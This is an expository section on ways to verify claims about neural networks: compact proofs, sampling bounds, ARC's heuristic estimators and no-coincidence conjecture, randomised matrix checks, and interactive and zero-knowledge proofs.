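The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-K study, gives an example in which the shortest proof is clearly an explanation. A circuit of logic gates has eight true/false inputs and always outputs "true". The brute-force proof checks all 256 input combinations. But the bottom half of the circuit is the negation of the top half, and the last gate joins them with "or". Confirming this structure takes 23 comparisons between parts of the circuit and also explains why the output never changes.

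In general, proof length is a less reliable measure of understanding. The mean+diff trick raised the subcubic bound from 35% to 70% without changing the number of operations or unexplained dimensions. The account of the mechanism was equally detailed in both cases, so the difference mostly reflects how well the proof used it. A faster matrix multiplication algorithm would shorten many of these proofs without revealing anything about the networks. Wu and colleagues avoid this complication by assuming the ordinary multiplication method when they compare how much computation the proofs require.

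The measure also leaves out the work of following the mathematical argument, because it counts only the program's run. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights about the Max-of-K transformers.

*Evaluating Explanations* lists simplicity and accuracy among the qualities of a good explanation. It rates compact proofs highly on both but poorly on unification, which means explaining many phenomena with the same ideas. The unification rating seems a little harsh for the Max-of-K study, where the same strategies worked on 755 networks and on lists of different lengths, although all the networks were trained to do nearly the same thing.

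A good explanation may also have no short proof. ARC considers proof "too strict" for large networks because a proof has to account for every interaction between their parts, including ones that have nothing to do with the behaviour. A researcher might reasonably explain a network by describing its main mechanism and saying that the rest is noise that averages out, but the claim about noise may be very hard to prove even if it is true. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why the errors don't build up.

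A high bound from a short proof is much better evidence about an interpretation than a low one, because it shows that the interpretation captures enough of the network to guarantee the stated accuracy. A low bound may mean that the interpretation is wrong, as it did for many of the permutation networks, but it may also mean that the proof bounded the noise too loosely. So Wu and colleagues don't think their vacuous bounds refute the coset explanation, which they still regard as partly right.

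## What is gained by accepting less than a proof?

Someone who can't prove a claim about a network can simplify the claim or accept a weaker guarantee for it. Claims about exact averages, patching with random sources and the accuracy of a large model are easy to state but often infeasible to prove. Sampling, heuristic estimates and randomised proofs give weaker guarantees for such claims without simplifying them, but these guarantees can fail in different ways.

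### What a sample without failures guarantees

Suppose a claim fails on a fraction p of inputs drawn from some distribution. The chance that n independent random inputs include no failure is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). This bound falls to 5% when pn is ln 20, or about 3. So if about 3/p samples include no failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Samples for 95% confidence | Samples for 99.9% confidence |
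|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| One in a million | 3.0 million | 6.9 million |

These numbers don't depend on the size of the network or on how expressive the language is, as long as someone can evaluate the claim on a single sample. For a patching claim, each sample is a pair of inputs, a base and a source.

The 95% describes the test, not the network. A network with a failure rate of p or more passes at most 5% of the time, so if people test 1,000 such networks, as many as 50 or so may pass.

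Anyone relying on the guarantee must also trust whoever drew the samples. A dishonest supplier whose network fails at exactly rate p can redraw the sample until the test passes, which takes about 20 attempts. An outsider can prevent this by choosing the random seed after the supplier has fixed the weights, but then has to run the whole test again. Some newer verifiers use more elaborate methods to give probabilistic guarantees, but *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* points out that these still lack certificates. Checking such certificates would require a theorem prover with a formal theory of probability.

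Choosing a circuit based on the sample takes more data, because the circuit that fits best may fit by luck. Covering N candidates at once requires ln(20N)/p samples. The MNIST network with 34 units has 2^34 possible circuits, which raises the requirement from 3/p to about 27/p. The increase is modest, but finding a good circuit among the candidates is still hard.

A low failure rate says nothing about the worst input. Suppose someone adds a third hidden unit, ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.999), to the running example and gives it an outgoing weight of 2,000. The claim y ≤ 1 now fails badly at (1, 0), where the output is 3, but it fails on only about one two-millionth of the square. A test with 2,995 uniform samples misses the failures 99.85% of the time. Its conclusion, that the failure rate is below 0.1%, is correct, but it is no help against someone who can choose the input. (The sampled vision circuits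 were often not robust for a similar reason: passing on a few images didn't rule out failures nearby.)

The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that supplied the samples. If no input is more than k times as likely in deployment as in the test, the failure rate is at most k·p. But if deployment inputs cluster around (1, 0), k is in the millions, so the bound is useless and the altered network could fail on nearly every input.

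### Estimates that assume independence

A heuristic argument analyses how a network or circuit works, as a proof does, but fills the gaps with default guesses. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the most important default, which is to estimate the average of X·Y as the average of X times the average of Y when nobody knows of a connection between X and Y. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities.

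The following circuit has the same output as one of their examples and the same first estimate. It has three random true/false inputs, z1, z2 and z3, and these gates:

- a = z1 or z2
- b = z2 or z3
- c = z1 XOR z3
- output = (a and c) XOR (b and c)

The task is to estimate how often the output is true. The estimate changes as someone points out connections between the gates:

| What the estimate takes into account | Calculation | Estimate |
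|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so each gate's inputs count as independent | 2 · 3/8 · 5/8 | 0.469 |
| Both "and" gates use c, so the output is true when c is true and a ≠ b | 1/2 · 3/8 | 0.188 |
| a and b both use z2, so they differ only if z2 is false and z1 ≠ z3 | 1/2 · 1/4 | 0.125 |
| c is always true when z1 ≠ z3 | 1/4 | 0.25 |

The last estimate is exact. The third is further from the truth than the second, even though it rests on a correct observation. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen with any estimator, and warn that someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find some.

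"Formalizing the Presumption of Independence" (2022) proposes turning this kind of reasoning into a heuristic estimator, a program that reads a claim and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. A proof checker returns no result until it receives a valid proof, while an estimator always gives an answer and revises it when it receives another argument. Its answers should follow basic rules, for example that the estimate for a sum is the sum of the estimates and that repeating an argument changes nothing. The paper sets six conditions for an estimator and reports no known estimator that satisfies them all.

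Structureless noise made many compact proofs vacuous. Heuristic arguments can handle this noise because they let us assume that small errors are unrelated and mostly cancel out, unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

They can also estimate probabilities far too small to estimate by sampling. In the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million, so its probability is 10^−18. Observing it directly would take about 10^18 samples, but estimating each event's probability separately takes roughly three million in total.

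### Can a checker recognise a good heuristic argument?

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this question into a mathematical conjecture. It starts from Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which map 3n bits to 3n bits so that different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output ends in ten zeros with probability 1/1,024. If the outputs were random, we would expect about 1,024 violations, and the chance of none would be roughly e^(−1,024). Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns an input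 that ends in zeros into an output that ends in ones.

According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time verifier that reads a circuit and an argument of polynomial length, such that

- for every circuit with property P, it accepts some argument, and
- for 99% of random circuits, it accepts no argument at all.

The first condition is completeness, as for proofs. The second is much weaker than soundness, because the verifier may accept arguments for some circuits that lack the property. ARC gives an example in which the verifier must do so. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest without any pattern. Such a circuit has property P with probability about 1/e, or 37%. Some of these circuits have the property only by luck, and the verifier must accept an argument for them too. Presumably the only argument available is that the first n bits stay the same,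 which is equally true of the 63% without the property.

The permitted errors are what make the conjecture plausible. Deciding whether a circuit has property P is coNP-hard, so a verifier that never accepted a false claim would show that NP equals coNP. (ARC's proof of hardness builds a reversible circuit from an ordinary one. The post states that the new circuit has property P if the original is satisfiable, but it has the property exactly when the original is unsatisfiable.)

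Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees little about a particular network. The 99% refers to randomly chosen circuits, while training selects a network for its behaviour, and a dishonest supplier might select one that fools the verifier. The conjecture also covers only extreme coincidences. Hilton, a researcher at ARC, explains that ten bits can describe about 1,000 possibilities, so we should expect about ten of them to be one-in-a-hundred events by chance.

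### What ARC's estimators can do

Since 2025, ARC has judged its estimators by comparing them with sampling. Its "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that an estimator with suitable advice about a network's structure can be as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The estimator has to be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't fully defined. Roughly, it can't extrapolate from the inputs it has examined to the rest without a reason based on the network's structure. If it runs a network on 100 of 2^n inputs and gets 1 every time, those runs alone can add only 100/2^n to its estimate of the average output.

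The clearest success concerns networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies plain fully connected networks with Gaussian inputs. Its method computes an approximate distribution of each layer's activations from that of the layer before, without running the network. For example, if a ReLU unit's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

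The simplest version of the method tracks the averages and the total variance. Other versions add the covariances between pairs of units, then statistics of three or four units at a time that measure departures from a Gaussian distribution. Each version treats the remaining statistics as too small to matter and drops them. This works for wide random networks because each unit sums many weakly related contributions.

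For networks with a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, the best version is provably faster than sampling at reaching the same average squared error, by a factor equal to the width, if the required error is small enough. The average is over random weights, so the theorem doesn't bound the error for any one network.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its estimation method with sampling by counting arithmetic operations. On ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions of the method outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version was worse than sampling. The paper adds that the programs often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had seriously optimised them for the hardware.

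The advantage was greater for rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

Trained networks are much harder, because the statistics that the method drops can become important during training. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks for testing estimators. Networks in the best-studied family are trained to read a list of numbers and find the position of the second largest.

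| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | About 99.99% | Estimate much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Estimate roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No estimate that competes with sampling |

For the smallest network, the researchers divided the inputs into six regions and showed that errors can occur only in a sliver along the line where the two numbers are equal. The sliver's width gave an error rate of about one in 13,000, close to the measured rate. In the network with 432 weights, they worked out what several units compute but couldn't turn this into a good estimate of accuracy. ARC says doing so would be a major research breakthrough. Even an ACAS Xu network has about 30 times as many weights.

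ARC has also opened the problem to others through a contest on AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests. Entrants estimate the average activations of randomly initialised networks from their weights. The first phase had ended by August 2026, according to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026).

### Wrong without warning

The main objection to heuristic estimates is that they can miss an important connection without any sign of the omission. Christiano and colleagues give the example of pairs of neighbouring whole numbers, x and x + 1, that are both prime. Treating the two events as independent implies that, with probability 1, there are infinitely many such pairs. In fact (2, 3) is the only one, because one of any two neighbours is even. The probability of 1 accounts only for chance, not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a connection between the events.

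In the catastrophe example, if the three one-in-a-million events always happen together, the probability of catastrophe is 10^−6, a trillion times the estimate. A few million samples could reveal this error. But if each event has a probability of 10^−15, no feasible number of samples can reveal it, so sampling can't check the estimates for which people most need a heuristic method.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* concedes that such an estimator "could have terrible performance" if its assumptions are false. ARC answers that some further argument would then explain the failure, and that the estimator could use this argument as advice. But someone has to find the argument first, and the post reports that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning structure into advice.

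The structure of a finished network may be infeasible to find. Most cryptographers believe that people can rewrite a program so that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to observe training and record the structure as it appears. The estimator would use this record as advice, even if it could not check it. ARC also considered requiring the advice to be checkable, but it would then let the estimator run longer by a factor of the network's size. For an ACAS Xu network, that factor would be at least 13,000.

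A heuristic estimate comes with no guarantee about a particular network. At best, a theorem or a set of experiments shows that the estimation method is accurate on average over networks of a certain kind.

### Randomised checking

Randomness can also make checking much faster without giving up a guarantee about every input. Suppose someone claims that the product of matrices A and B is C. A checker can pick a vector r of random whole numbers modulo a prime above a billion and test whether A·(B·r) equals C·r, which avoids multiplying A by B. The test always passes if the claim is true, and passes with a probability below one in a billion if it is false.

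When GPT-2 small reads 1,024 tokens, the first half of a feed-forward layer multiplies a 1,024-by-768 matrix of activations by a 768-by-3,072 matrix of weights. Computing the product directly takes about 2.4 billion multiplications, while checking it with the random test takes 6.3 million, 384 times fewer. The calculation has to use whole numbers, because floating-point rounding would make correct products fail the test.

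The matrix test catches any wrong entry with the same high probability, even if someone chose the error to be as hard to find as possible. This guarantee depends only on the checker's random numbers, which the other party must not know in advance. A sampled test, by contrast, can miss a rare failure because it never examines the inputs where the failure occurs.

An interactive proof extends this idea to claims that would take far too long to check directly. The checker asks a prover a series of random questions, and a false claim survives only with tiny probability. The standard method for sums is the sum-check protocol. On inputs of 0 and 1, the running example computes

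g(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2

Suppose the prover claims that the four outputs add up to 2.

1. The prover sends a formula for g(t, 0) + g(t, 1), which simplifies to 1 for every t. The checker adds its values at t = 0 and t = 1 and gets 2, as claimed.
2. The checker picks a random number for x1, say 5. The prover now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 1.
3. The prover sends g(5, t) = 5 − 9t. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and −4, which add up to 1.
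4. The checker picks a random number for x2, say 3. The formula gives 5 − 27 = −22, and the checker confirms that g(5, 3) = −22.

A prover who claims the sum is 3 has to send a false formula in the first step, such as 1 + t. At t = 5 this gives 6 instead of 1, so the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round, and the checker will almost certainly catch it in the last step. The prover escapes only if the checker randomly picks a number at which the false and true formulas give the same value. Two different straight lines agree in at most one point, so if the checker picks from a billion numbers, the chance of escape over the two rounds is at most two in a billion.

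With n inputs, the checker goes through n rounds instead of 2^n cases. It can therefore confirm an exact count quickly, although computing one is #P-hard. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time checker. PSPACE includes claims with nested quantifiers over true/false variables and claims such as "all inputs of this ReLU network satisfy Q". Some of these claims probably have no short ordinary proof.

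### The prover's work

Interactive proofs reduce the computation needed to check a claim, but not the computation needed to find out whether it is true. In the sum-check protocol, the prover still has to add up all 2^n values in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues make the same objection to protocols for statements whose ordinary proofs are exponentially long, where the checker is efficient but the prover has to do exponential computation.

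An interactive proof moves most of the work to the prover, whereas knowledge of the network's mechanism reduces the total work. For Max-of-K transformers on lists of four numbers, a prover could carry out the brute-force proof once, on a version of the network that uses whole numbers, and convince many checkers that each do far less work. For lists of 20 numbers, no prover could do the brute-force computation, but the cubic strategy, which uses knowledge of the mechanism, remains feasible.

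The protocol also adds work for the prover, because it works only with polynomials and ReLU isn't a polynomial. A common solution is to split each number into bits and use the sign bit to decide whether the unit is on. With 32-bit numbers, this adds dozens of values and constraints per unit.

For verification queries, starting from an ordinary certificate would usually be better. The prover runs a verifier such as Marabou, obtains the proof tree, and uses a cryptographic protocol to prove that a checker would accept it. The outsider receives a short proof instead of tens of thousands of vectors. The prover has to do the original search and also prove each step of the checker's calculation, so this approach helps most when many people want to check the same result.

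Cryptography can also remove the need for the prover and checker to interact. The prover computes the "random" questions by hashing the claim and the earlier answers, so anyone can check the finished proof later. A dishonest prover can try many false proofs in private, so the chance that any one of them passes must be much smaller than one in a billion. The guarantee also depends on the assumption that no feasible computation can break the hash function.

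A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. A company could publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights, a short string that fixes them without disclosing them, and then prove a property of the committed network. The property could refer to hidden units, for example that some circuit of ten units is patching-robust on a given domain, and the proof would not reveal the circuit or the weights. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* concerns proofs of this kind for logical formulas.

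Such a proof is about the committed weights, so customers also need evidence that the company runs those weights. The company can attach another proof to each answer, showing that the committed network produced it, but generating that proof adds computation to every run.
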